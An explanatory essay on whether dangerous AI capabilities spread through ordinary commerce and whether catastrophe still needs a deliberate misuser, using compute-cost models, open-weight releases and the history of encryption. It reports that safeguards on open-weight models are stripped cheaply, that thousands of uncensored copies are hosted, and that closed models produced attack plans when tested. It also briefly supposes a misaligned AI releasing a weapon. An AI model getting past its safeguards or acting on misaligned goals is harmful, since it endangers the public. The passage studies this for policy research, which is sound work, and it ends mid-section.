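# Does dangerous AI spread through ordinary business, and does catastrophe still need someone who chooses it?

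## The two claims and the terms they use

Companies and universities build artificial intelligence (AI) systems for ordinary purposes such as writing software, answering questions and studying proteins. Some of these systems can also help a person break into computer networks or work on a weapon. For years researchers have asked how this help might reach people who want to do harm, and what else would have to happen before it led to a catastrophe.

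One answer combines two premises. The *diffusion claim* is that ordinary commercial and research activity spreads dangerous AI abilities without any *malicious decision*, meaning a choice made in order to cause harm. The *necessity claim* is that a catastrophe still requires a particular actor who chooses to misuse the technology.

Either claim can be true without the other. Suppose firms sell powerful AI systems to one another in the ordinary course of business, and the systems interact so badly that an economy collapses, though nobody wanted it to. In that case, the diffusion claim is true and the necessity claim is false. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) cites a similar event on a smaller scale, the 2010 "flash crash", when trading algorithms from many companies wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market in minutes, before people stepped in and reversed the damage. Now suppose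 instead that an intelligence service builds an AI hacking system and gives it to a militia, which shuts down a country's hospitals. This case is consistent with the necessity claim, but the diffusion claim does not describe it, because the intelligence service spread the capability in order to hurt people.

The necessity claim is also easier to refute than the diffusion claim, because it is universal and a single credible route to catastrophe without a misuser would disprove it. The diffusion claim describes a general tendency, so it could survive a few deliberate handovers. *AI and Cheap Weapons*, an online essay about what its author calls "Proliferation by Default", accepts the diffusion claim but rejects the necessity claim, because it allows that a misaligned AI system, one pursuing goals its makers never intended, might release a weapon itself.

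### From a new ability to a disaster

The argument assumes that someone creates a capability, the capability spreads, a person or group that intends harm gets hold of it, and harm follows.

A *dangerous capability* is an ability of an AI system that could substantially help someone cause mass harm, for example through cyberattacks or weapons development. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) expect most such abilities to appear first in models from the developers who spend the most on computing power. Those developers build the *frontier models*, the most capable in existence at a given time. There are exceptions. AlphaFold, a system that predicts protein shapes, took roughly a thousandth of the computing power used for the language model GPT-3, and Pilz and colleagues think similar tools could matter for biological weapons.

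A developer may not know what its model can do. Pilz and colleagues distinguish a model's performance, which is measured directly (for example, by how well it predicts the next word of a text), from its capabilities, the real problems it can solve. A capability can appear abruptly even though performance improves steadily, and sometimes outsiders discover it only after release.

Many dangerous capabilities are also *dual-use*, meaning they can be used for both beneficial and harmful ends. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) give the example of software that examines other software for weaknesses, which defenders can use to fix the weaknesses and attackers can use to break in. They doubt that AI researchers can simply avoid such work, since many of the tasks most worth automating are dual-use.

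*Diffusion* is the spread of a capability to more people and organisations, by any route, and *proliferation* is the diffusion of a dangerous capability. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* uses "diffusion" in a slightly narrower sense. It defines adoption as one person's or firm's decision to use a technology, and diffusion as the social process through which adoption rises. This distinction helps explain how a capability can spread widely without anyone choosing that outcome, since each adopter decides only whether to use it.

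How a model spreads determines how much control anyone keeps over it. A developer can keep a model on its own servers and sell access through an application programming interface (API), which carries customers' requests to the model and returns its answers. The developer can then watch for abuse and cut customers off. It can also publish the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make the model work. Pilz and colleagues call the spread that follows publication irreversible. Spies or criminals may also steal weights that a developer meant to keep private, and outsiders may train an equivalent model themselves, which becomes cheaper over time.

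An *open-weight model* is one whose trained weights anyone can download, run and modify. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), users of such a model can trivially disable external safeguards such as content filters, and advanced open-weight models are only several months behind the frontier. Here, the *lag* is the time between a capability's first appearance in a frontier model and its availability in an open-weight model. A figure for models in general is only a rough guide to this lag, because any one dangerous ability might arrive sooner or later than the average.

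*Uplift* is the increase in a person's chance of completing a task when given AI help, compared with the help already available. It matters more than access to the model, because someone can have the model and still be unable to carry out the attack. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and intended to kill, yet, as *AI and Cheap Weapons* recounts, it failed to make anthrax and botulinum toxin weapons because its members did not understand what they were growing. Competent advice might have given such a group a great deal of uplift, though it would give a trained microbiologist less.

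*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on open-weight models, reports no widespread catastrophic misuse of them so far but warns against treating that absence as evidence of safety.

Nuclear weapons spread differently, because a government normally decides to build one and then spends years and large sums producing the material for it. Civil nuclear technology spreads through trade and makes a weapon quicker to develop, but someone still has to decide to build it. *AI and Cheap Weapons* attributes the difference to cost. Even with free expert advice, a government seeking nuclear weapons would still have to pay for enrichment and heavy industry. Expertise, which AI supplies, is the main obstacle to making a biological weapon and almost the only obstacle to making a cyberweapon. In a reply to a reader of the paper, the author suggests cryptography as a closer parallel, because governments once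 controlled it for strategic reasons and it became commonplace when computing power became cheap.

This makes *nonproliferation*, policy that tries to keep a dangerous capability from reaching more actors, harder for AI than for nuclear weapons. Nuclear inspectors can concentrate on a small number of governments and materials, but a dual-use AI model goes out to customers, who may include the people the policy is meant to stop. The difference is one of degree, since states also seek AI weapons on purpose, and Pilz and colleagues point out that frontier models need large computing clusters, which governments could oversee. The other broad kind of policy is *adaptation*, which reduces the harm done by a capability that has spread or will spread, for instance by fixing software vulnerabilities before attackers exploit them.

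### Misuse, accident and structure

By 2019, writers on AI policy mostly divided AI risks into misuse and accidents. *Misuse* occurs when a person or group uses an AI system to cause harm on purpose. An *accident*, in this literature, is harm from a system that behaves in a way nobody intended, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that these two categories left too much out. They added *structural risk*, which arises from incentives and competition among many actors, with no single culprit or malfunction.

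Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that when people ask who misused a system, or which system failed, they focus on the last step before the harm. The remedies they think of then address that step too, such as punishing the offender or training better engineers. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought that in many situations, changing one person's behaviour would leave the risk about the same. They compared this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

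One of their examples is the view that European railway timetables, which forced all-or-nothing mobilisation, helped to bring on the First World War, though they acknowledge that historians dispute this. They also describe how AI might help a state to track its rival's hidden missiles, so that even a defensively minded government would feel pressure to strike early in a crisis. They leave open how plausible this is. Their best-documented case is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim in time for emergency braking and that engineers had switched the emergency brake off. The engineers worried that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting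 the project.

An event can have both a structural cause and a culprit. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post that builds on Zwetsloot and Dafoe, treats structure as a way of looking at any risk, rather than as a third category alongside accident and misuse. In one of its examples, a researcher releases a model because doing so helps their reputation and journals reward it, and someone else then uses the model to generate misinformation. Both the incentives and the malice help explain the harm. So pointing to structural causes does not by itself refute the necessity claim. A critic needs a case in which structural causes lead to harm without anyone misusing AI.

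Later classifications have kept the general scheme. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Applied to either list, the necessity claim amounts to saying that only the first item can end in catastrophe. This is a strong claim, easily confused with the trivial one that misuse needs a misuser. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of risks described in earlier literature, codes each risk by who causes it and whether they mean to. It consistently codes misuse as human and intentional, as the word's meaning would suggest, but this doesn't settle whether catastrophe also needs a misuser.

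### What "nobody decided" can mean

People who say that nobody decided to spread a dangerous capability may mean that nobody wanted the harm, or that nobody's choice settled the outcome. With either meaning, it is easy to overlook the many choices that people make for other reasons even though they can see what might follow.

A ransomware gang that attacks a hospital makes a malicious decision. A company that publishes a model's weights to win customers, knowing that some criminals will download them, makes a choice for profit that foreseeably enables harm. A scientist who publishes a method to advance the field may also foreseeably enable harm. Sometimes nobody chooses the outcome, as when ten laboratories would all prefer to release their models slowly but all release them quickly because each fears losing ground to the others.

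Critch and Russell classify societal harms from AI by asking whether a unified group created the technology, and whether its creators expected a major impact, anticipated harm, and intended it. If no unified group was responsible, they call the case "diffusion of responsibility", which is unrelated to the diffusion of capabilities. Harm that the creators anticipated but did not intend is "willful indifference", and harm they intended is weaponisation, by criminals or by states. Two further types cover creators who misjudged the size of the impact or its character. The scheme is less helpful for the case at the centre of the two claims, in which one party builds the system and another abuses it, because the questions about intention concern the creators.

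The middle class also needs dividing. A commenter under the *Clarifications* post borrows a scale from law: intent, a known side effect, a known chance of a side effect, a chance the person should have known about, and an event the person could not have been expected to foresee. Uber's engineers belong somewhere in the middle of that scale, though many people would call the crash an accident and some critics reject that label. The diffusion claim rules out only malice as the driver of the spread, so it is consistent with firms and scientists making many choices, some of them reckless.

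### One tool, from the laboratory to the crime

In a hypothetical case, a security firm trains a model for penetration testing, in which a client pays someone to attack its network and report the weak points. The firm sells access through an API. Two years later, competitors have overtaken the firm, and it publishes the weights to win back attention. A criminal downloads them, removes the safeguards and uses the model to lock up the computers of a hospital group that has not updated its software.

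In 2018, Brundage and colleagues imagined a similar scenario, in which AI tools for finding software flaws first make large corporations and governments safer. After a year or two, organised criminals adopt the same methods and build ransomware that infects hundreds of millions of devices. The defenders' emergency countermeasures then disable millions more.

For each step in the hospital case, we can ask whether the attack could have happened without it, whether it was enough to cause the attack, and how easily someone could have changed that step.

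- **Training the model.** This attack needed it, though a similar attack might have used another firm's model. Training was far from sufficient: for two years the tool did useful work. Preventing it would have cost clients a good defence.
- **Selling access.** The attack did not need this, since the criminal never touched the API. It was also the easiest step to control, because the firm could vet its customers and close accounts.
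- **Publishing the weights.** This attack needed it, but publication harmed nobody until someone acted. A few executives could have decided otherwise in one meeting beforehand, and afterwards nobody could reverse it. If a rival was going to publish an equally capable model six months later, holding back would have bought six months, which is still time for hospitals to update.
- **The criminal's choice.** The attack needed it, as any misuse does. It was not sufficient, because the same person with the same wishes could have done much less without the tool. To change it, the police would have had to deter or find one person among everyone who downloaded the model.
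- **The outdated software.** The attack needed this too, and it was harmless until someone exploited it. One hospital group can fix the problem with money and staff. Fixing it in every hospital is slow.

Four of the five were necessary to the attack as it happened, and none was sufficient. The criminal's choice was necessary, but so were the training, the publication and the neglected updates. Only the criminal acted in order to hurt people. That matters a great deal for blame, but a government can't tell from it where a given amount of money or regulation would prevent the most harm.

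Suppose 10,000 people can run the model, and each independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of attacking someone with it in a given year. The chance of at least one attack is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 63%. Stopping one of those people would leave it at about 63%. Reducing the number who have the model to 1,000 would lower it to about 10%, as would deterrence that cut each person's chance by 90%. Real people are neither identical nor independent, so the figures are only an illustration. In every version an attack requires someone to choose it, so the necessity claim is true whether the chance of an attack is 63% or 10%.

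This doesn't show that publication is always the right place to act. If only one group had both the wish and the skill to do harm, watching that group would work better than any rule about model weights. The avalanche reasoning applies to publishers as well as criminals. If twenty firms are ready to release equivalent models, stopping one achieves little. Only better defences at the hospitals or a rule that binds all twenty firms would change the risk much.

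## The case that dangerous capabilities spread without anyone intending harm

If twenty firms can train a dangerous model this year, many more may be able to a few years later, because the cost of training a model to any fixed standard keeps falling. Felix Choussat, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, calls this "proliferation by default". He wrote *AI and Cheap Weapons* and a sequel, both from 2025, about the falling cost of building AI systems. By "default" he means that if governments do little, prices will drop and more people will build or steal powerful models. He thinks governments could still prevent this, and he expects falling prices to matter more than any company's decision to give a model away.

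### Skills that sell

Dangerous capabilities can spread without anyone setting out to build a weapon, because many of the skills that customers pay for are also useful to attackers. Software is the clearest case. To find a bug, a coding assistant has to work out how a program behaves when it receives input its author didn't expect, and an intruder needs to know the same thing. A hired penetration tester differs from a criminal in having the network owner's permission, which a model can't easily check.

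Choussat's *AI and Cheap Weapons* gives examples from other sciences. Governments enforce the ban on chemical weapons largely by monitoring ingredients, and the most effective nerve agents need ingredients with no commercial use. A chemical company might pay for a model that finds cheap substitutes for expensive industrial compounds, and the same model could help someone make a banned compound without the monitored ingredients. Some medical researchers do gain-of-function work, altering a virus to give it new abilities so they can study how it infects people. A model that helped them could also help someone make a dangerous pathogen.

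These examples are hypothetical, and the overlap between useful and dangerous skills probably varies. A firm can hardly build an excellent coding assistant without giving it many of the skills a hacker wants. But a drug company might do well with a model that knew little about making viruses spread, so a developer could perhaps leave that knowledge out at little commercial cost. Developers can also train models to refuse harmful requests. Choussat considers refusals unreliable because developers can't foresee every ability a model has, and because anyone who has a copy of the model can train it to stop refusing.

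### The access effect and the performance effect

Commercial demand explains why the first firm builds a capability. To explain how others come to have it, Pilz and colleagues use a small mathematical model. Someone invests *i* dollars in training. The price performance of hardware, f_h, converts this money into a computing budget *b*, counted in operations:

b = f_h(i)

The efficiency of the training methods, f_a, then converts the computing budget into performance *p*:

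p = f_a(b)

Putting the first equation into the second gives performance as a function of money:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Both conversions improve over time. Engineers make chips that perform more operations per dollar, and researchers find methods that get more out of each operation. The same investment therefore buys higher performance next year, which Pilz and colleagues call the *performance effect*. It also takes less money to reach any given level of performance. If a level costs $100 million this year, the same sum will buy something better next year, so a smaller sum will be enough to reach the original level. This is the *access effect*. Each improvement produces both effects, so a discovery that helps a leading company build a better model also helps a poorer group build last year's model, provided that the group can learn of it.

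Prices have followed this pattern. According to figures that Pilz and colleagues collected, training a program to classify the images in ImageNet, a standard test, with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so the cost fell by a factor of about 3.8 a year. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, a fall by a factor of about 3.2 a year. Meanwhile, the most ambitious training runs became more expensive. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023, more than twenty times as much as GPT-3.

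Pilz and colleagues imagine a large company, a smaller firm and an individual, each training models on a fixed budget. A capability appears once a model passes some level of performance. The large company reaches that level first. As efficiency improves, the smaller firm reaches it too, and eventually the individual does, by which time the large company is far ahead. If the capability is dangerous, the individual now has it, even though all three were only training the best model they could afford.

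### How long a high price keeps people out

The model gives the direction of change but not its speed. Suppose the cost of a capability falls by a factor of *r* each year. If it costs *C* today, it will cost C/r^t after *t* years, and someone with a budget of *B* can afford it when C/r^t equals B. Solving for *t* gives:

t = ln(C/B) / ln(r)

For a capability that costs $100 million and a group that has $1 million, C/B is 100. The group has to wait about 4.2 years if r is 3, about 2.6 years if r is 6, and about 1.7 years if r is 16.

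Researchers disagree widely about r. The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024), which covers models from 2012 to 2023. It looks only at pre-training, the main stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text. It found that better methods doubled the value of each unit of computation every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), a gain of about 2.7 times a year (range 1.8 to 6.3). At these rates, the group with $1 million could wait from two and a half to nearly eight years.

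Gundlach and colleagues reached a similar figure in 2025 from the falling price of AI. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes their paper, which used only open models to keep competition between sellers from distorting the result. They then divided out the falling price of hardware, which left an efficiency gain of about three times a year.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives much higher estimates. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Using models from 2023 to 2025, the author recorded the smallest amount of training computation that had so far reached each score level on a combined benchmark. A line through the records for each level shows how fast the required computation fell. The median fall was 16 times a year, and a weighted average was about 60. The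 author forecast a fall of about 20 times for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. One commenter on the forum version thought a yearly fall of 16 to 26 times was reasonable for the computation needed to reach benchmark scores, but too high as a measure of progress in methods.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter essay from a research institute that tracks AI trends, reviews the published estimates, whose error bars stretch from 1.1 to 300 times a year. The author's best guess is 10, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. The data are poor because companies often don't disclose how much computation they used, and because models soon score so highly on a benchmark that it can't measure further progress. As a result, researchers sometimes draw a trend through a handful of points, and one such line implied an improvement of 30,000 times a year. More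 elaborate statistics don't solve the problem. One of the author's earlier papers assumed that all companies had equally good methods at any given time, and Parker Whitfill argued that this could have made progress look as much as nine times too fast.

| Yearly gain (r) | Years until $1 million is enough | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.6 | Low end of Epoch AI's and MIRI's ranges |
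| 3 | 4.2 | Gundlach and colleagues; close to the central estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* |
| 6 | 2.6 | Near the high end in *Algorithmic progress in language models* |
| 10 | 2.0 | Epoch AI's best guess |
| 16 | 1.7 | MIRI's median |
| 60 | 1.1 | MIRI's weighted average |

MIRI's approach is the most relevant here because it measures how cheaply anyone can reach a level that someone else has already reached, and it includes the later stages of training. But it depends heavily on benchmarks, which developers can train for. The older estimate is steadier but stops in 2023. Because the formula uses logarithms, the wait varies less than the estimates of r do. Raising r from 3 to 16 shortens the wait by two and a half years, and at r = 2 it is under seven years. Most of these estimates count computation rather than money, so cheaper hardware shortens the wait further. If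 price performance doubles every two years, as Pilz and colleagues report for the chips used in machine learning, a threefold yearly gain in methods becomes a 4.2-fold fall in cost a year, and the wait drops from 4.2 years to 3.2.

The formula assumes that r is the same for everyone, and there is some evidence that it isn't. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the gains from better methods depend on the size of the training run. Most of the gains came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind modern language models, whose advantage over older designs grows with scale. Ten years of better methods may have improved efficiency 22,000-fold for large runs, but only about 20-fold for a run of 10^16 operations, which is less than hardware alone contributed.

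This weakens the access effect for very small projects, though probably not for the group with $1 million. Training GPT-3 took about 10^23 operations. If $4.6 million was a fair price for that in 2020 and price performance has doubled every two years since, $1 million in 2026 buys roughly 1.7 × 10^23 operations, about ten million times as many as the run in the example used. The estimated gains at this scale are large but uncertain, because the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations and the rest is extrapolation, as Epoch AI points out.

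### An older forecast and the models of 2026

Choussat tried to estimate when AI could give expert advice across all the sciences, including those that a biological weapon requires. He started from a 2023 estimate by Barnett and Besiroglu that a model would need about 10^35 operations, ten billion times as many as GPT-4, to write scientific papers that a judge could not distinguish from a human expert's. Assuming that effective computation per dollar would roughly triple every year, he expected a leading company to be able to afford such a model by the early 2030s, and the cost to fall to single-digit millions of dollars by the end of that decade.

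The stated numbers don't quite produce that result. At GPT-4's reported price, 10^35 operations would cost about $10^18. If that cost fell threefold every year from 2023 to 2039, it would still be about $23 billion, far more than a terrorist group has. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, a calculator built on the same framework, treats such requirements as an upper bound and adjusts them downward. This would reduce 10^35 to roughly 10^32 and the 2039 cost to about $30 million. So the forecast is roughly right only if the lower requirement is correct and efficiency keeps improving at the same pace for sixteen years. Choussat himself expects the gains to reach limits of about 250-fold for hardware and 10,000-fold for methods. Together, those gains would cut the cost by a factor of 2.5 million, but even the $30 million figure requires a factor of 43 million.

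No training run up to 2026 has come near either requirement, so nobody has tested the dates. The models of 2026 cast doubt on the method, which treats extra computation as the main route to new abilities. Epoch AI observes that capabilities recently improved for a year without much growth in training computation, and suspects that better data explains it. If so, some dangerous abilities could arrive well before the forecast suggests. An attacker also may not need a model that can pass for a scientist. Specialised tools such as AlphaFold can take far less computation. In July 2026, Choussat argued in AI Frontiers that attackers willing to kill indiscriminately with drones need hardly any new technology.

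### How governments lost control of encryption

Choussat finds cryptography, the making and breaking of codes, the most useful comparison. In 1943 the US Navy paid about $50,000 (roughly $1 million today) for each of its Bombes, machines that helped break German codes. For decades after the war, serious work on codes needed either special hardware or mainframe computers that cost millions. Few organisations outside government could afford them, so the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence service, had only a few to watch. When IBM developed new encryption tools in the 1960s and 1970s, the government could confine them to users such as banks and the military.

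In the late 1970s, academic researchers developed and published public-key encryption, which lets two people communicate in secret without first agreeing on a key. The US government spent much of the next two decades fighting the spread of such methods in court and through export rules. At first, publication did little to weaken the government's control, because ordinary computers were too slow to run RSA, the best known of the new methods, and the company that sold it almost went bankrupt. By the early 1990s personal computers were fast enough. The internet carried the software across borders despite the export rules, and by about 2000 the government had lost control. Encryption spread because academics wanted to publish and computer companies wanted customers. Neither group was trying to help criminals, though criminals now use encryption too.

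AI has the same combination of commercial demand, cheaper computing and researchers who favour openness. But encryption mostly protects people, so the government's defeat made online banking and private messages possible. Choussat fears that AI could turn out the way encryption would have if cheaper computers had made codes easier to break. Banks and governments would have become more exposed every year, and the researchers who published their methods would have done great harm.

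If he is right about that, his comparison with encryption is weaker evidence that governments will lose control of AI. Banks, software companies and the public all gained from strong encryption, which gave them reason to oppose the controls. If AI clearly helped attackers more than defenders, the same groups would have reason to support controls, and governments would have reason to spend far more on enforcing them.

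Nobody yet knows whether AI favours attackers or defenders, and the answer may differ from field to field. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists advantages for both. Attackers need to succeed only once, and they choose whom to strike and when. Defenders design the networks, can monitor them, and outnumber the attackers. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, concludes that the balance will vary between tools and that decisions about research and deployment can shift it. In *AI and Cheap Weapons*, Choussat is also unsure who would win a contest between AI systems, but he expects attackers to do well against old software that nobody updates but important services still depend on.

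AI also resembles encryption in being expensive to develop and almost free to copy. A trained model is a file that fits on a portable drive, and as training gets cheaper, more organisations will hold such files and some will guard them badly. In 2023 Meta meant to give its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but within about a week someone posted it on the forum 4chan. Nobody can take back a leaked file. In 2017 hackers published an NSA tool for breaking into Windows. Microsoft had about a month's warning, yet Russian hackers used the tool later that year in an attack that caused over $10 billion of damage.

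Someone who steals a model for money or attention isn't trying to cause harm, so such thefts still fit the claim that dangerous capabilities spread without anyone intending harm. The claim doesn't cover a government that steals a model to build weapons with it.

### What could slow the spread

The performance effect gives critics their best reply. If a new method makes training ten times more efficient, a company with 1,000 chips can train its old model on 100 of them and use the other 900 to train a better one. If leading companies always have better models than everyone else, they can give defenders a head start. Pilz and colleagues suggest that a company could use its newest model to find software vulnerabilities before weaker models can exploit them. It could also run many more copies than an attacker could afford. Choussat accepts that this head start exists and calls it a nonproliferation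 window.

How much this head start helps depends on how people use it. A company's better model doesn't protect a hospital from a criminal's attack unless someone has used that model to repair the hospital's software. Pilz and colleagues doubt that companies will always build such defences unprompted, and think governments may have to pay for them. Defensive systems may also need access to sensitive networks and permission to act without waiting for a human, which carries its own risks. A head start could help much less in biology, because even a very good model might fail to find a cure for a toxin that a weaker model helped design.

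The lead may also shrink. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a company that spent heavily on a better one would gain almost nothing, while everyone else could catch up. Pilz and colleagues call this a performance ceiling. If a dangerous task has such a ceiling, defenders can't count on having a better model than attackers, though they may still be able to run more copies of it.

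Another objection is that followers can't use methods they don't know about. OpenAI published GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019 but almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues conclude that new methods now spread mainly through leaks, independent rediscovery and employees who change jobs. Some leading companies also design their own chips, and probably pay less to use those chips than their customers do.

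Secrecy of this kind must slow some followers down, but MIRI's fast rates come from the years after companies had become secretive. One reason may be that a follower can learn from a model without knowing how it was built. In *distillation*, developers train a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the compute. Any company that sells access to its model therefore has to hand over outputs that a competitor could train on, though it can forbid such training and look for suspicious customers.

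Followers still need computing power, but as training gets cheaper they depend less on the large clusters that governments could oversee. In *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, Kembery (2024) argues that existing controls rest on a "Big Compute" paradigm, in which dangerous capabilities depend on large infrastructure. Kembery expects smaller, decentralised models that people can train without anyone noticing. For the next few years, though, the most capable new models will probably still come from large clusters.

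The argument from falling costs is weakest in biology. Cheap training can give almost anyone access to expert advice, but making a pathogen also requires materials and difficult laboratory work. Pilz and colleagues note that controls on laboratory equipment and the screening of DNA orders could stop people who already have the knowledge. *AI and Cheap Weapons* gives more weight to knowledge, arguing that a terrorist group can afford a basic laboratory. Choussat's example is al-Qaeda, which built a laboratory and tried to produce anthrax between 1999 and 2001, but struggled because its members knew too little about the disease.

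The al-Qaeda case is hard to interpret because it is unclear whether its members lacked facts or laboratory practice. A good model could have supplied the facts, but written instructions might have done little to make up for a lack of practice, however cheap the model was to train. Hacking has no equivalent obstacle, because a model that can write a working attack can often run it as well. Falling training costs are therefore a better guide to the spread of cyberattack capabilities than to the spread of biological weapons.

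## The case that the spread consists of decisions that could have gone otherwise

Cheaper training lets more companies build a given capability each year, but it doesn't explain why one of them publishes its model's weights, or why a website hosts copies that no longer refuse harmful requests. In early 2025, as *Beyond the Binary* recounts, OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek announced comparable models. OpenAI kept its weights private, while DeepSeek published its own. The two companies were at about the same technical level, so the state of the technology can't have determined whether each company published its weights.

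Critics of the diffusion claim start from cases like this. They accept that few people in the industry want to hurt anyone, but they object that phrases such as "business as usual" hide particular decisions by people who could have decided differently and often knew what was likely to follow.

### The Belfer Center's pre-mortem

Planners doing a pre-mortem imagine that a disaster has already happened and work backwards to its causes. In *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Harvard's Belfer Center, October 2026), computer scientist Stephen Casper and several colleagues examine how specific mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a first major cyber, biological or chemical attack. They finish with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how such an attack may occur.

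Casper explained the reasoning in a Harvard Gazette interview, *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026). An attack counts as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. Some frontier AI laws use the same thresholds. Casper expects the attackers to use an open-weight model or a closed model with poor safeguards. He sees credible risks within months or a year or two, if they don't exist already. Open-weight models have stayed about six months behind closed ones, so he thinks one of them could match the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by about Christmas 2026. A major attack by people using a well-protected closed model would count against his view.

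Casper is confident about closed models because their developers can combine many safeguards. A developer can leave hazardous biology out of the training data, train the model to refuse harmful requests, monitor what users ask and what the model does, and cut off anyone who keeps asking about biological hazards. Some of these safeguards are expensive. Casper says the best refusal training usually takes over a million hours of processor time. They also make the model less useful to some legitimate users, such as virologists. But he thinks a company that uses all of them can make its model very secure against consistent misuse. If he is right, a company with a poorly protected closed model has usually chosen to save money or to keep the model more useful.

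Publishers of open-weight models have fewer options, but they do have some. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) sorts the available safeguards by stage: choosing the training data, training, evaluation, deployment, and monitoring after deployment. Safeguards at the early stages matter most because the publisher can't take the model back once it is released, but they don't yet offer much protection. In his talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper (2025) said that careful selection of data makes a model about ten times harder to tamper with, but that current techniques resist a couple of hundred steps of hostile retraining at best. He told the Harvard Gazette that such retraining costs a few thousand dollars at most.

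Distributors make choices too. Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, hosts many that users have modified to answer any request. Casper found about 7,000 in 2025 and spoke of 15,000 a year later. Tech Against Terrorism, a British nonprofit, found more than 29,000 repositories that advertised models as uncensored or without safeguards, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. These counts probably used different search methods, so they don't give a reliable growth rate, but they show that the site's managers could find such models by searching. Removing the models would make them harder for casual users to find, though copies elsewhere would remain.

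The same nonprofit tested more than 130 models on requests that a terrorist might make. One of Meta's open-weight models scored 97 out of 100 for refusing, while a modified copy scored about 3. The test measured whether a model answered, not whether anyone could have acted on the answer. Apart from one extremist chatbot, the researchers found no evidence that terrorists or extremist groups were using the models. The results are good evidence that stripped models are easy to get, but they show little about how much harm those models have done.

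Other results from 2026 fit poorly with Casper's account of closed models. Open and closed models scored about the same on the nonprofit's test when nobody had tampered with them. In November, the US Government Accountability Office reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks when its investigators asked, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*. These companies may know how to protect their models and not have done everything they could, or the safeguards may work less well than Casper thinks. The tests don't show which explanation is right, and only the first supports the charge that the companies chose badly.

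The full title of Casper's talk calls powerful open-weight models "inevitable", and he told the Harvard Gazette that any harmful capability that can exist will eventually proliferate widely. But he thinks decisions affect how often serious incidents happen and how well societies endure them. This view is compatible with the diffusion claim and conflicts only with the further idea that, because the spread would have happened sooner or later, nobody's decision made much difference.

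### Whether a known side effect is an accident

In the discussion below his post *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), AI researcher David Krueger wrote, "A known side-effect is not an accident." He argues in the post that calling an unintended disaster an accident makes it sound unpredictable, when developers may have known about the risk and failed to take it seriously.

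Krueger was writing about AI systems that escape human control, but his point also applies to publishing model weights. A company that releases a popular open-weight model in 2026 doesn't want anyone to strip the model's safeguards, but it can predict that someone will do so within weeks, because people have done this to thousands of earlier models.

Several readers thought Krueger had misunderstood the word "accident". John Wentworth replied that industrial accidents usually involve an obvious risk that nobody had dealt with. Rohin Shah pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Steven Byrnes wanted to keep some term that distinguishes developers who want a disaster from those who don't, since newcomers tend to assume that any AI catastrophe must be deliberate.

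They are right about ordinary usage, since official accident reports often assign plenty of blame. But Krueger's substantive point doesn't depend on the choice of words. The diffusion claim rules out only malice, so it doesn't distinguish a careful company from a reckless one.

How much the company knew also matters. A company that publishes a model can be nearly certain that somebody will remove its safeguards, fairly confident that somebody will use it for fraud, and quite unsure whether anyone will use it to kill people. Krueger's objection is strong against a company that denies foreseeing the removal of safeguards. Critics who accuse a company of enabling a mass killing would also need evidence that it had reason to expect one.

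Krueger also complicates the case for blaming individual companies. He worries that people who hear about accidents will conclude that developers need only be more careful, and will overlook the incentives that push all of them towards less caution. Rob Bensinger, another commenter, saw a similar problem with calling the risk "recklessness", because researchers who don't feel reckless at work would assume the term described somebody else.

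### Reasons for publishing and for holding back

OpenAI gave an unusually explicit justification when it published its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI's researchers first tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could, a procedure they called malicious fine-tuning. For biology, they trained the model on tasks related to creating a biological threat and let it browse the web during training. For hacking, they trained it on "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a system built for practice.

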